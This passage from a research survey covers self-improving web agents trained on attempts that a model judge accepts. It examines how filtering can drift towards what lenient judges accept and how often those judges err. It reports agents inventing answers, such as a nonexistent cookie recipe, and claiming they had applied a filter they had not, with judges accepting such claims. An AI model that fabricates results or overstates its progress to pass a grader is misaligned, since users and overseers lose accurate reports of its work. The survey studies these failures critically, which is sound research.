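OpenWebVoyager closely matches this situation: its small student model learned to write like GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then judged its attempts. There are also reasons to expect less bias. Li and colleagues found almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama, and the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. A web judge also grades one attempt instead of choosing between two answers, and it can check the answer against screenshots.

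A constant bias in GPT-4o's grading would raise all of the agent's scores, including the one after the warm start, and leave most of the gain intact. To produce a false gain, the bias would have to grow during training, but not by much. After the warm start, the agent failed 515 WebVoyager tasks according to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had come to accept about 7% of those failures, that would account for the entire gain of 38 tasks. This is plausible because the agent increasingly gave an answer, sometimes an invented one, where it had previously run out of steps, and a judge can easily reject an attempt with no answer.

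The agent probably did get better on familiar sites. Its increase from 7 tasks to 22 on Mind2Web's seen sites is hard to attribute to luck or a slightly more lenient judge. But the experiment can't show that the agent's own attempts caused the improvement, and it doesn't test the more ambitious idea that an agent can improve when graded by a model only as capable as itself. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o itself completed 64.1% of the WebVoyager tasks and the small agent completed 25.8%. The agent was still learning from a much stronger model, through both that model's demonstrations and its choice of which of the agent's attempts to repeat.

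## How repeated rounds changed the agent's behaviour

OpenWebVoyager's success rates measure how often GPT-4o accepted the agent's work. The paper also reports counts of steps, answers and restarts after each phase, which give some idea of how the agent worked. Over three rounds, the agent answered more readily, stopped sooner and left websites for Google more often. Users might welcome some of these changes, but some may be drift towards whatever GPT-4o accepts.

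### More answers, right and wrong

Each round began with a first attempt at 480 new practice tasks. The share of first attempts that ended in an answer rose from 74.6% in the first round to 91.5% in the third, while the share that GPT-4o accepted rose only from 10.4% to 18.8%. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

| Agent making the attempts | No answer | Answer rejected | Answer accepted |
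|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 122 | 308 | 50 |
| After round 1 | 62 | 341 | 77 |
| After round 2 | 41 | 349 | 90 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of accepted answers rose by 40 and the number of rejected answers by 41. GPT-4o accepted 14% of the agent's answers at first and 21% later, so they became somewhat more reliable. But the agent also gave more wrong answers, which can be worse than no answer because a user can at least see when an agent has failed to finish. The comparison is rough because each round used different tasks.

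Some answers contained information that was not on any page the agent had visited. For example, the final agent had to find a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe on Allrecipes that takes less than an hour. It found none and answered with "Classic Chocolate Chip Cookies". He and colleagues think it made this up from the word "Classic" in the accessibility tree. The agent gave the recipe 4.5 stars, 15 minutes of preparation and 45 minutes of baking, and incorrectly gave the total time as an hour and ten minutes.

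A judge could reject that answer without looking at a screenshot, because the figures the agent gave for the recipe fail both requirements. An invented recipe with five stars and a time of 40 minutes would be much harder to catch, especially as WebVoyager's grading prompt told the judge to believe the answer about anything the screenshots didn't show. Filtering therefore removes clumsy inventions from the training data more reliably than convincing ones. He et al. write that the agent often invented answers but give no count, so it is unknown whether this became more common.

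### Leaving the website for Google

The OpenWebVoyager agent restarted from Google Search in 61 of the 643 WebVoyager test attempts after the warm start, then in 75, 88 and 142 after the three rounds. Successful attempts that included a restart rose from 8 to 40, while successes without one hardly changed, at 120, 129, 124 and 126. So 32 of the 38 extra successes involved a restart.

He and colleagues had encouraged this behaviour by starting 460 of the warm-start tasks at a search engine, partly to show the agent that it could search when navigation failed. In one successful attempt, the agent wrongly concluded that it had to log in to search GitHub, restarted from Google, and found the release page it needed.

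This workaround is sensible for someone who only wants a fact, but less useful when the task depends on the site's own filters or forms. It is consistent with Xue and colleagues' finding that an agent limited to a Google search and one opened result could solve about half of a WebVoyager sample. The counts don't prove that restarting caused the gain, because the agent might have solved some of those 32 tasks on the original site. But they give little sign that the agent became much better at operating the sites themselves, and scores on individual sites varied too widely to show whether it did.

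### Shorter attempts

On WebVoyager, attempts that ended in an answer averaged 6.47 steps after the warm start, then 6.17, 5.89 and 5.47 after successive rounds. He et al. describe a cycle in which the agent finishes in fewer steps as it learns a site, so the attempts it collects for the next round are shorter, and training on them shortens later attempts further. They suggest that this may also have led to more invented answers, because the agent tends to stop after a certain number of steps instead of continuing to search.

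The paper's own figures don't support the middle step of this cycle, in which the training data gets shorter. The accepted attempts used for training averaged 6.2 steps in the first round, 6.5 in the second and 6.4 in the third. Successful test attempts shortened only slightly, from 5.26 steps to 5.07.

The shortening must therefore have come mostly from attempts whose answers GPT-4o rejected. If the agent answered about as often on the test as in its practice attempts, these rejected attempts shortened from roughly 7 steps to 5.6. This is more worrying than a general speed-up because it suggests the agent gave up sooner on tasks it was failing.

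A simpler explanation may be that longer training taught the agent to give an answer after about six steps, whether or not it had found one. Every attempt in the training data ended in an answer, because the researchers had discarded GPT-4o's unfinished demonstrations and GPT-4o accepted only finished attempts from the agent. The demonstrations also averaged 6.2 steps. The missing comparison run, with further training on the demonstrations alone, would have tested this too.

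### How filtering multiplies a behaviour

Even if training attempts don't get shorter, filtering can still favour a bad habit. Let pₖ(b) be the share of attempts in round *k* that use behaviour *b*, and let a(b) be the share of those attempts that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts a total share Aₖ = Σ pₖ(b) a(b), summed over all behaviours. If researchers keep every accepted attempt, behaviour *b* makes up pₖ(b) a(b) / Aₖ of the training set. An agent that imitates this set exactly will use the behaviour just as often in the next round:

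pₖ₊₁(b) = pₖ(b) · a(b) / Aₖ

A behaviour spreads if the judge accepts it more often than average. Whether it is correct matters only through its effect on the judge.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived an equation of this form for models retrained on outputs that users had picked. They proved that the average reward keeps rising and that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. For a judge that accepts or rejects, the corresponding result is

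Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + Varₖ(a) / Aₖ

where Varₖ(a) is the variance of the acceptance rates across the agent's attempts. A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions judged success can't fall, whatever happens to true success.

Suppose an agent searches carefully in 80% of its attempts and gives a quick, plausible answer in the other 20%. Careful search is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts exactly those attempts. Quick answers are right only 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 70% of them, including all the correct ones. The ratio of quick answers to careful searches then grows by a factor of 0.7/0.6 each round:

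| Rounds of training | Quick answers | Judged success | True success | Precision of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 90% |
| 3 | 28% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 86% |
| 10 | 54% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 57% |

The judge's standards stay the same throughout, but the agent produces more of the kinds of answers that the judge often misgrades. As a result, the judge's precision falls and its false positive rate rises from 14% at the start to 32% after ten rounds. An error rate measured before training can therefore greatly understate the judge's later errors. After three rounds, the number that OpenWebVoyager ran, true success has fallen by less than two points, which a test of 643 tasks would probably not detect.

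### What slows the effect

Practice is meant to make careful search work better, but the example leaves out this improvement. If the judge came to accept careful search more than 70% of the time, careful search would spread instead. The calculation also assumes that the judge and the mix of tasks stay the same, and that the agent trains only on the latest accepted attempts and imitates them exactly.

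OpenWebVoyager also kept at most one accepted attempt per task. The formula still holds for each task individually, but easy tasks no longer dominate the training set, so hard tasks get more weight. On hard tasks, a larger share of the accepted attempts are wrongly accepted, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also argues for mathematics.

Mixing in warm-start demonstrations slows the drift considerably. If the agent's own attempts make up a share *m* of the training data and the demonstrations make up the rest, then

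pₖ₊₁(b) = (1 − m) · p_demo(b) + m · pₖ(b) · a(b) / Aₖ

where p_demo(b) is how often the demonstrations use the behaviour. In OpenWebVoyager, *m* was about 15% in the later rounds, measured in steps. If the demonstrations contain the original 20% of quick answers, the agent's share settles at 20.5%. It settles at 23% if *m* is one half, and reaches 54% only if *m* is 90%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that mixing in reference data keeps a model within a bounded distance of that data.

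The demonstrations hold back good behaviour as well as bad. They also make it unlikely that filtering alone produced the large changes in OpenWebVoyager's agent. Restarts are a good test of this. After the warm start, GPT-4o accepted 13% of test attempts with a restart and 21% of those without, so the simple formula predicts fewer restarts in the next round, but they increased. Restarting may still have been the better choice on the tasks where the agent was stuck, which can't be checked from these totals, but repeated training on the demonstrations is at least as plausible a cause.

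Keeping accepted attempts from earlier rounds would increase *m*. OpenWebVoyager tested this in its second round, but on too few tasks to show whether keeping or discarding them is better. The test also covered only one round and raised the agent's share of the training steps only from 15% to 24%, so it was unlikely to reveal drift even with many more tasks.

### Models trained mainly on their own output

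*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent without a stronger model as teacher. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that worked from page text alone, attempted OpenWebVoyager's 1,516 warm-start tasks on live websites. The original version of the model judged the attempts, and those it accepted accumulated from round to round. GPT-4o graded only the final tests. On 473 WebVoyager tasks, the agent scored 33.0% before training and 38.7%, 38.2% and 38.7% after the first, second and third rounds.

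Fang and colleagues attribute the first gain to better formatting and familiarity with the tasks. They think the score then plateaued because the agent explored less, repeating familiar routes and finding little new to learn. They didn't measure this directly, but they found that the trained agent rarely proposed different actions for the same page unless asked to. Adding practice on web pages generated by another copy of Llama raised the score to 42.5%, though a gain of four points on 473 tasks could be due to chance. The experiment shows no decline, but three rounds may be too few for one to appear.

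Longer experiments outside the web do show declines, especially without a filter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own images for 40 rounds. The digits degraded badly without a filter but became clearer when a verifier removed poor images each round. Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering moves the learner towards the verifier's assumptions. A stricter verifier changes the speed of this drift but not its endpoint. Unless the verifier is unbiased, early gains level off and may reverse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also concludes that selection biases tend to grow over rounds, and that collapse comes sooner when each round uses more of the model's own output.

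Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared filters over five rounds of school mathematics. The model started at 80.5%. These were its scores after the last round:

- With no filter, it fell to 73.2%.
- When Zhang kept solutions that matched the model's own most common answer, it reached 85.1%.
- When Zhang kept solutions with the correct answer, it reached 85.8%, slightly below its peak of 86.6% in the third round.
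- When Zhang also checked the arithmetic and consistency of each solution, it reached 91.0%.

The last filter discarded about a third of the solutions with correct answers because their reasoning failed a check. According to Zhang, correct answers reached by lucky guesses teach bad reasoning. If so, a judge that checks only a web agent's final answer could cause drift even if it never accepts a wrong answer. The evidence is limited to one small model, and the tests cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish in time. Web agents also have no equivalent of recomputing a sum, because no automatic check can confirm that a click was sensible.

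Repeated training can also fail when the judge makes no errors. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, with automatic tests as the reward. In one long run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200. Success rates also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. Lin attributes this to the model narrowing onto a few patterns that had earned rewards and losing its broader ability to write code. This kind of collapse is visible because the training score falls, whereas the score keeps rising when a model drifts towards a lenient judge.

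### Agents that save notes instead of retraining

All of these experiments changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other self-improving agents keep the model fixed and add to a store of written lessons or skills. In their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches and warn that errors can accumulate over repeated updates in either.

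Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two systems on recreated websites and business software. In both, a model wrote down lessons or reusable procedures after each task, which the agent could consult on later tasks. The researchers gave this model the benchmark's true score for each attempt, so the failures they found don't come from a lenient model judge.

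Across three runs of each experiment, results varied more with the memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's code-hosting tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with the ReasoningBank system. Each run's early successes and failures determine what the agent remembers, so small differences between runs can grow. In OpenWebVoyager, the attempts accepted in one round similarly shape the next agent, but He and colleagues report only one training run per setting.

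The order of the tasks mattered more. In WebArena's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. With the tasks shuffled, the success rate was 4.5 points lower than that of the same agent without a memory.

Vague tasks also produced bad lessons. One WebArena request on a shopping site was to "show me something that could alleviate" jaw clenching. The expected result was a mouth guard, but the agent advised seeing a dentist and failed. A lesson about collecting patient details before giving medical advice was then added to its memory. Supplying the scoring criteria, browser error messages and clearer instructions recovered only 31% of the performance lost through shuffling.

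The map tasks provided the closest parallel to filtered imitation. When the map site failed to load, the agent estimated travel distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent saved the method in its notes and used it on later tasks, and the earlier it was saved, the more it spread. A person could find this bad lesson in the notes and delete it, which is much harder to do with a habit stored in a model's weights.

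### Efficiency or haste

Shorter attempts may be a real improvement. An agent that has learned where a shop's price filter is needs fewer clicks, and the number of steps also fell during OpenWebRL's training in 2026. OpenWebVoyager's agent completed more tasks as its attempts got shorter, at least by GPT-4o's grading. The average length of successful attempts could understate any gain in efficiency, because the later agent may have solved longer tasks that the earlier one could not, and restarts add steps.

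However, familiarity with the sites can't fully explain the shorter attempts, because the largest reduction came on the six sites where the agent had never practised. Finished attempts there shortened from 9.28 steps to 6.16, while successes rose only from 7 to 11 out of 106, and most of the agent's answers were still wrong.

To tell whether the later agent is more efficient or merely hasty, researchers could give it and the earlier agent the same tasks and have people grade the results. A more efficient agent will take fewer steps on tasks that both agents complete correctly, while a hasty one will stop sooner on tasks it gets wrong, and more of its answers will contain claims that no visited page supports.

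*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents that search for facts invent answers. Its method rewards correct answers and trains the model to criticise its own searches. This reduced the average rate of invented answers from 17.6% to 12.6%, so repeated training doesn't have to encourage invention. But those agents trained on questions with known answers, so they got no reward for plausible inventions.

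The judge's verdicts can't replace this measurement. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write true success as p(1 − q), where *p* is the share of attempts the judge accepts and *q* is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. This assumes the judge never rejects a correct attempt. True success falls whenever growth in *q* outweighs growth in *p*, as in the example above, where *p* rose from 62% to 65% and *q* from 10% to 25%. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this fall from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted attempt were correct, so someone has to check a sample of accepted attempts by other means.

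Having people grade around 100 accepted attempts from an early round and 100 from a late one would usually be enough to detect a fall in the grader's precision from 90% to 75%. OpenWebVoyager accepted only 564 attempts across all three rounds, so people could have graded every one.

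## Late 2024 to 2025: models propose the practice tasks

Training on live attempts requires a supply of tasks as well as a judge, and a fixed list of tasks soon limits how much the agent can improve. With filtered imitation, the agent learns little from tasks it always completes and nothing from tasks it never completes. Fang and colleagues reused the same 1,516 tasks in every round of WebEvolver, and their agent stopped improving after the first round.

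A list written by people also covers few websites. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing collections cover no more than about 200 popular sites, while a public archive of the web lists over 300 million hosts. People also write poor tasks for sites they don't know. On less popular sites, only about 40% of their tasks could be done, compared with more than 80% of those that language models wrote.

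A task proposer is a model that writes the practice tasks. OpenWebVoyager used one to write variations on existing tasks, and later systems gave it a larger role. This removes the shortage of tasks but adds a second source of error. Users want an agent with a high value of

E[ R(q, τ) ], for tasks q drawn from C

where C is the range of tasks that people really ask for and R is true success. Training instead raises

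E[ J(q, τ) ], for tasks q drawn from Ĉ

where J is the judge's verdict and Ĉ is whatever the proposer writes. An agent can now improve at the wrong tasks even if every verdict is correct.

### Tasks from little more than a website's name

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, combined a proposer, an agent and a judge in one system. (WebArena's first author is a different Zhou.) The proposer was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 13 of the WebVoyager sites, its prompt contained the site's name and a single example task, about the price of an Apple computer. The proposer wrote 25 tasks at a time until the pool held 100,000.

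The prompt required each task to need at least three to seven steps, work without signing in, and not depend on the user's location or the current time. A person had to be able to complete the task every time, and a judge had to be able to tell whether the agent had completed it from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer.

The agent was LLaVA-1.6, an open model, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. It worked from a screenshot with numbered labels, without the accessibility tree, and could take at most ten steps. It could initially complete almost none of the WebVoyager tasks, so before it trained on its own attempts, the researchers fine-tuned it on 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 other sites. They used all of these attempts, although Claude judged only 25% of them successful.

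In each round, the agent then made 4,096 attempts at tasks from the pool. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each attempt from the task, the final answer and the last three screenshots. Unlike WebVoyager's judge, it had to reject any claim that the screenshots didn't support, and the prompt warned it to expect invented answers. This rule also rejects true claims that only earlier pages support.

Zhou and colleagues describe the training as reinforcement learning. They minimise

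−E[ (Σₜ rₜ) · (Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) ]

where rₜ is the reward at step *t*, sₜ is what the agent observes and aₜ includes its reasoning. The only reward comes at the end and is 0 or 1, so the first sum is just the verdict J and the method is filtered imitation, as the paper acknowledges.

### What the practice added

Claude 3 Sonnet graded the first two sets of results below, and coded checks graded the third. "WebArena Easy" consists of 108 original map tasks and 100 simplified tasks on a forum and a shop.

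| Agent | WebVoyager, practised sites (557 tasks) | Sites without practice (500) | WebArena Easy (208) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, warm start | 14.9% | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA 7B after PAE | 22.3% | 16.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, with Qwen2-VL-7B as proposer and judge | 21.7% | 13.7% | 23.1% |
| The same, with Qwen2-VL-72B as proposer and judge | 23.6% | 15.9% | 26.0% |
| LLaVA 34B, warm start | 22.2% | 16.1% | – |
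| LLaVA 34B after PAE | 33.0% | 21.4% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.4% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.4% | 1.4% | 7.5% |

Miller's formula gives the 7B agent's gain a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 11.9 points on sites it practised on and 3.1 to 11.3 points on sites it didn't. The interval for its WebArena gain is −1.2 to 14.4 points, so that gain could be due to chance, although the agent improved on all three sites. These intervals are rough because PAE's scores are running averages over training.

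The result on sites where the agent did not practice is much better evidence of transfer than OpenWebVoyager's four extra successes on 106 tasks. But these sites may not be entirely new to the agent. There are 85 of them, the warm start also used 85 sites, and the paper refers to the same appendix for both lists. If they are the same sites, the agent had already imitated Claude on them. The gain would still show that practice on 13 sites helped on others, because the warm-start agent had the same advantage.

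The experiments with Qwen2-VL-7B test whether a weak model can train a stronger agent, which OpenWebVoyager's experiments could not test. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the WebVoyager tasks as an agent, but when it proposed the practice tasks and judged the attempts, LLaVA improved from 14.9% to 21.7%, nearly as much as with Claude in those roles. Claude graded the final test but not these training attempts, so the gain can't have come merely from LLaVA learning what Qwen2-VL-7B accepted.

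This supports the view that judging is easier than doing. But Qwen failed as an agent mostly because it lacked low-level skills, such as choosing the right button, that a judge doesn't need. The experiment is weaker evidence about judges that lack the knowledge or reasoning a task requires. LLaVA had also started from Claude's demonstrations, so the system still relied partly on a stronger model.

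People checked 200 attempts from each of several agents. They disagreed with the judge on 8.6% of attempts, and the published breakdown implies a false positive rate of about 6% and a precision of about 83%. If the same error rates held for the weaker warm-start 7B agent on WebVoyager, about a third of the attempts the judge accepted would be failures.

Two other kinds of judge did worse. One graded every step, but so leniently that the agent performed worse after training than before. The other wrote a WebArena-style checking program for each task, but often invented the web address the agent was supposed to reach, which made most tasks impossible to pass.

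The strict grading may have reduced hallucinations. When PhD students sorted the agents' failures by cause, hallucinations fell from 37% to 23% for the 7B agent, and errors in carrying out actions fell from 45% to 21% for the 34B agent. Some of the new behaviour resembled OpenWebVoyager's restarts. On one GitHub task, for example, the trained agent went to Google when it found no direct link to the page it needed.

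### More websites, with a stronger model making the attempts

PAE's agent learned from its own attempts. Two projects from early 2025 expanded the supply of tasks much further, but their agents learned by imitating a large model's attempts, which is closer to a very large warm start than to self-improvement.

Trabucco and colleagues called their system InSTA. They took the million most-linked sites from the web archive and gave Llama 3.1 70B only each site's address. The model either wrote one task or marked the site as unsuitable, and 150,000 sites remained after 14 hours of computing. Llama then attempted every task, working from page text, and judged each attempt from the list of actions and the final page. Its verdict was a probability r of success, from which the researchers computed a confidence

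conf = 2 · |r − ½|

The judge's confidence score is 0 when it is undecided and 1 when it is certain. The judge was correct on 81.7% of attempts overall and on 93.1% of those where it was certain, with a precision of 0.87. It was certain of success on 16.7% of tasks, or about 25,000. The researchers then kept only attempts where the judge was also certain that the agent had been "on the right track", the agent took at least three actions, and there was no server error, block or human-verification test. This left 7,463 attempts, about 5% of the original number.

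Adding this data to human demonstrations helped most when demonstrations were scarce. It raised the share of correct steps on Mind2Web by a relative 89.5% when there were 32 human actions to learn from, and by 12.1% when there were 256. With the full human set, it made little difference on the official test.

On 500 attempts held back from InSTA's data, it more than doubled the share of correct steps. However, those attempts came from the same proposer, agent and judge as the training data. The score measures how closely a trained agent copies Llama's actions, not whether the agent would finish the tasks.

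A later version did test finished tasks. According to *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, a summary of that work, Qwen3-235B made and judged the attempts, and the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned from about 10,500 of them. On 3,000 generated tasks, the small model's score rose from 11.5% to about 56% by Qwen3-235B's grading. Three other judges also found a large improvement, but the judges disagreed about how the small model compared with larger ones. On WebVoyager, only two of the four judges ranked it above two of the larger models.

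Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Explorer*, argued that tasks written without visiting the site miss most of what its deeper pages offer. In their system, GPT-4o looked at a homepage, wrote a loose task and took the first step. After every further step, it revised the task to fit what it had found. One attempt on Amazon began as a search for the day's deals, became a search for a deal with at least 30% off, and ended with a particular Wi-Fi router. After each attempt, GPT-4o wrote a final task description from what it had done and judged whether the attempt fulfilled it.

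This produced 175,000 attempts, of which GPT-4o accepted 94,000, covering 49,000 web addresses. Each attempt cost 15 cents, or 28 cents per accepted attempt. By comparison, Pahuja and colleagues put the cost of a human demonstration in Mind2Web at 85 cents.

After training on about 30,000 accepted attempts, two small models completed more of the 83 live test tasks, which require the agent to reach certain pages. Phi-3.5V went from 2 completed tasks to 15, and Qwen2-VL-7B went from 12 to 16. GPT-4o completed 21. The gain for Phi-3.5V is clear, but the four-task gain for Qwen2-VL-7B may be due to chance.

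Explorer's acceptance rate of 54% is high partly because GPT-4o wrote the final task after seeing the attempt. In ordinary use, a person states the requirements first, and the site may make them hard to meet. An agent trained on Explorer's attempts sees few examples of continuing to search when the first result doesn't meet a fixed requirement.

### Invented pages and deliberate exploration

Other researchers still trained agents on their own experience but tried to make it more varied. To get WebEvolver's agent past its plateau, Fang and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the web. Given the current page and an action, the simulator predicted the next page's accessibility tree. The agent retried its failed tasks on these simulated pages for up to seven steps. The original Llama judged the attempts, and those it accepted were added to the first round's training data.

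The simulator can draw on Llama's existing knowledge of websites. For instance, it listed plausible options for GitHub's sorting menu, although its training data contained no attempt that opened that menu. But its pages get worse as errors build up. GPT-4o rated the first predicted page at 73% on average and the third at 45%. Fang and colleagues regard this as harmless because the agent is learning to choose actions, not to predict pages. However, the judge can check only whether an answer matches the invented pages.

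The paper's claimed 10% gain over OpenWebVoyager is relative. The agent's score rose from 38.7% to 42.5% with the simulated attempts, a gain of about four points. The baseline was Fang and colleagues' own version of OpenWebVoyager's loop, run with Llama. The original OpenWebVoyager agent's score of 25.8% is not a fair comparison because that agent used a much smaller model and was tested on a longer list of tasks.

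The simulator helped more during the test. The agent suggested up to three actions, the simulator predicted two steps ahead for each, and GPT-4o chose the most promising. This raised the score to 51.4%, above the 38.8% that GPT-4o reached as an agent. Searching in the simulator also avoids the risk of searching on a live site, which Agent Q did. But GPT-4o helped choose the actions and also graded the results, so this last gain did not come purely from self-improvement, and the grading was not independent.

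*Learning to Adapt* (2026) describes SCALE, in which an agent explores without a task. One model plays three roles: selector, predictor and judger. The selector tries to pick an action whose result the predictor will get wrong, such as clicking a site's logo. The predictor then predicts the result, for example that nothing will happen. The software performs the click, the browser goes to the homepage, and the judger compares this with the prediction. The selector tries another action if the prediction was right. Wrong predictions become training data for the selector and the predictor, while the judger stays fixed.

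Judging a prediction is easier than grading a whole task, because the judger only compares the prediction with the pages before and after one action. SCALE also keeps a map of the pages it has visited and returns to those it hasn't fully explored. GPT-4o then helped turn the recorded actions into 15,042 single-step tasks, 3,780 longer ones and 6,886 questions about pages, across 19 live sites. The agent does the exploring itself, but the tasks and reasoning come partly from a stronger model.

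SCALE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from about 4% to 12% on recreated shop, classifieds and forum sites, and its successes on 165 WebVoyager tasks from 1 to 13. The selector seems to have contributed little to this. When the agent explored at random instead, it visited fewer than half as many pages but still scored 10.4% on the recreated sites, compared with 11.6% for the full method. This may be because some results, such as the headline behind a news link, stay unpredictable however well the agent knows a site, so the selector can choose actions from which the agent learns nothing.

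### How proposed tasks go wrong

A proposer that hasn't visited a site may propose a task that can't be done there. One PAE task was to find a cinema's current showtimes on OpenStreetMap, which doesn't list them. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues gave the proposer ten screenshots of each recreated site. The agent then completed more of its practice tasks on the map site, but its test score there rose only from 19.5% to 21.7%, a gain of about two tasks.

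In InSTA, human workers tried tasks written for 100 sites. They reported that they could complete 75% of the tasks written by Llama, 89% of those by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 54% of those by other people. Llama wrote the tasks for the full run, so perhaps a quarter of them were impossible.

Impossible tasks waste attempts and lower the judge's precision, because every accepted attempt at one is a mistake. Suppose the agent completes 20% of possible tasks and the judge accepts every success and 6% of failures. If all the tasks are possible, the judge's precision is 81%. If a quarter are impossible, it falls to 75%, and in about one in 13 accepted attempts the agent answers a question that had no answer on the site. Explorer largely avoids this by fitting the task to pages that GPT-4o has already reached.

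Tasks on live sites also go out of date. Zhou and colleagues dropped Google Flights and Booking from their test because changes to the sites had made the tasks impossible. Their rule against tasks that depend on the current time reduces the problem in training, but it removes many ordinary requests about travel and events. The problem matters less for InSTA and Explorer, because their agents train by imitating recorded attempts and never have to repeat the task.

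Tasks can also be too hard for an agent to learn from. After its warm start, PAE's 7B agent completed only 1.4% of WebArena's original forum tasks and 5.8% of its shop tasks. About half of those successes were lucky guesses, such as answering "N/A" when the task was impossible. The researchers wrote easier versions of these tasks because the agent would otherwise have had almost no successes to train on.

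The opposite problem, tasks that are too easy, is harder to notice because filtering for successful attempts favours them. If half the tasks are easy, and the agent completes 40% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, 89% of its successes come from easy tasks. PAE's request for at least three steps and InSTA's minimum of three actions remove only the most trivial cases. *WebGym* (2026) attributes many failures on new tasks to overly simple practice tasks in earlier work. WebRL addresses this more directly by writing new tasks from failed ones and keeping those of suitable difficulty.

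Proposers also tend to produce certain kinds of task. InSTA's most common categories were searches for news, recipes, products, tutorials, event schedules and health information. Its later version forbade tasks that require a login, change a website or use a second site. These rules are sensible when software makes thousands of unsupervised attempts on other people's websites, but they exclude bookings, posts and account settings, so an agent can become very good at looking things up without practicing those tasks. Filters can narrow the range further. Explorer's researchers removed attempts with more than two scrolls so that their agents wouldn't scroll too much, which probably also removed tasks that involve reading a long list.

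Vague tasks are the hardest for a judge to grade. One of Explorer's tasks was to search for flights from Seattle to New York and "explore various flight options", and one of InSTA's was to find a scenic hiking trail in the Blue Ridge Mountains. Almost any reasonable attempt could pass. InSTA's feasibility test wouldn't catch such tasks, because workers reported their own success and could easily call a vague task complete.

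A clear task can become vague when the judge relaxes its requirements. In Explorer's Amazon example, the final task was to buy the router, and GPT-4o accepted the attempt because the agent had clicked "Buy Now" and started the checkout. The system's instructions told the agent to stop at any request for payment, so it couldn't have bought anything.

PAE has the strictest of these filters, since the judge must be able to grade every task from three screenshots and an answer. The rule also prevents the agent from practising tasks whose evidence is spread over many pages, such as comparing the delivery terms of five shops, because the judge could not grade them from so few screenshots.

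## 2025: checks against human labels show how often judges err

The agent can learn from an attempt only after a judge has graded it. Most researchers had checked their judges on no more than a few hundred attempts. In April 2025, two papers compared judges with human graders on a larger scale and found the judges less reliable than earlier checks had suggested.

### Twelve judges against expert labels

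For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five test sets. WebArena and VisualWebArena use recreated websites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on pictures. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as IT requests. Only AssistantBench, with 33 tasks, uses the live web.

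Six researchers who study web agents graded the attempts using the screenshots, actions and reasoning. A second person graded GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. If the disagreements were evenly split, each person would reject about 13% of the attempts that the other accepted, so even a careful human grader would have a precision of only about 87% on these tasks.

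None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o, which read the agent's actions, its reasoning and the accessibility tree of the last page. Its precision was 69.8%, and it accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts (its recall). By these figures, it accepted about 351 of the 1,106 test attempts, and about 106 of those were failures. The weakest judge had a precision of 52.5%.

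The coded checks in WebArena and the other test sets made the opposite mistake, rejecting attempts that had succeeded. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of successes. For example, one task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The check required exactly "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave this answer. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3%, the coded checks 25.6%, and the GPT-4o judge 50.0%. The judge and the coded checks both ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent there, while the experts put it nine points below.

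The expert labels may be lenient. Rosset and colleagues regraded 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose an item pictured with a mobile screenshot. By that stricter standard, the judges' precision would probably be even lower.

### Believing the agent's own account

Lù and colleagues describe typical errors of the GPT-4o judge but don't count them. The judge readily accepted what the agent wrote about its own progress. In one task, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

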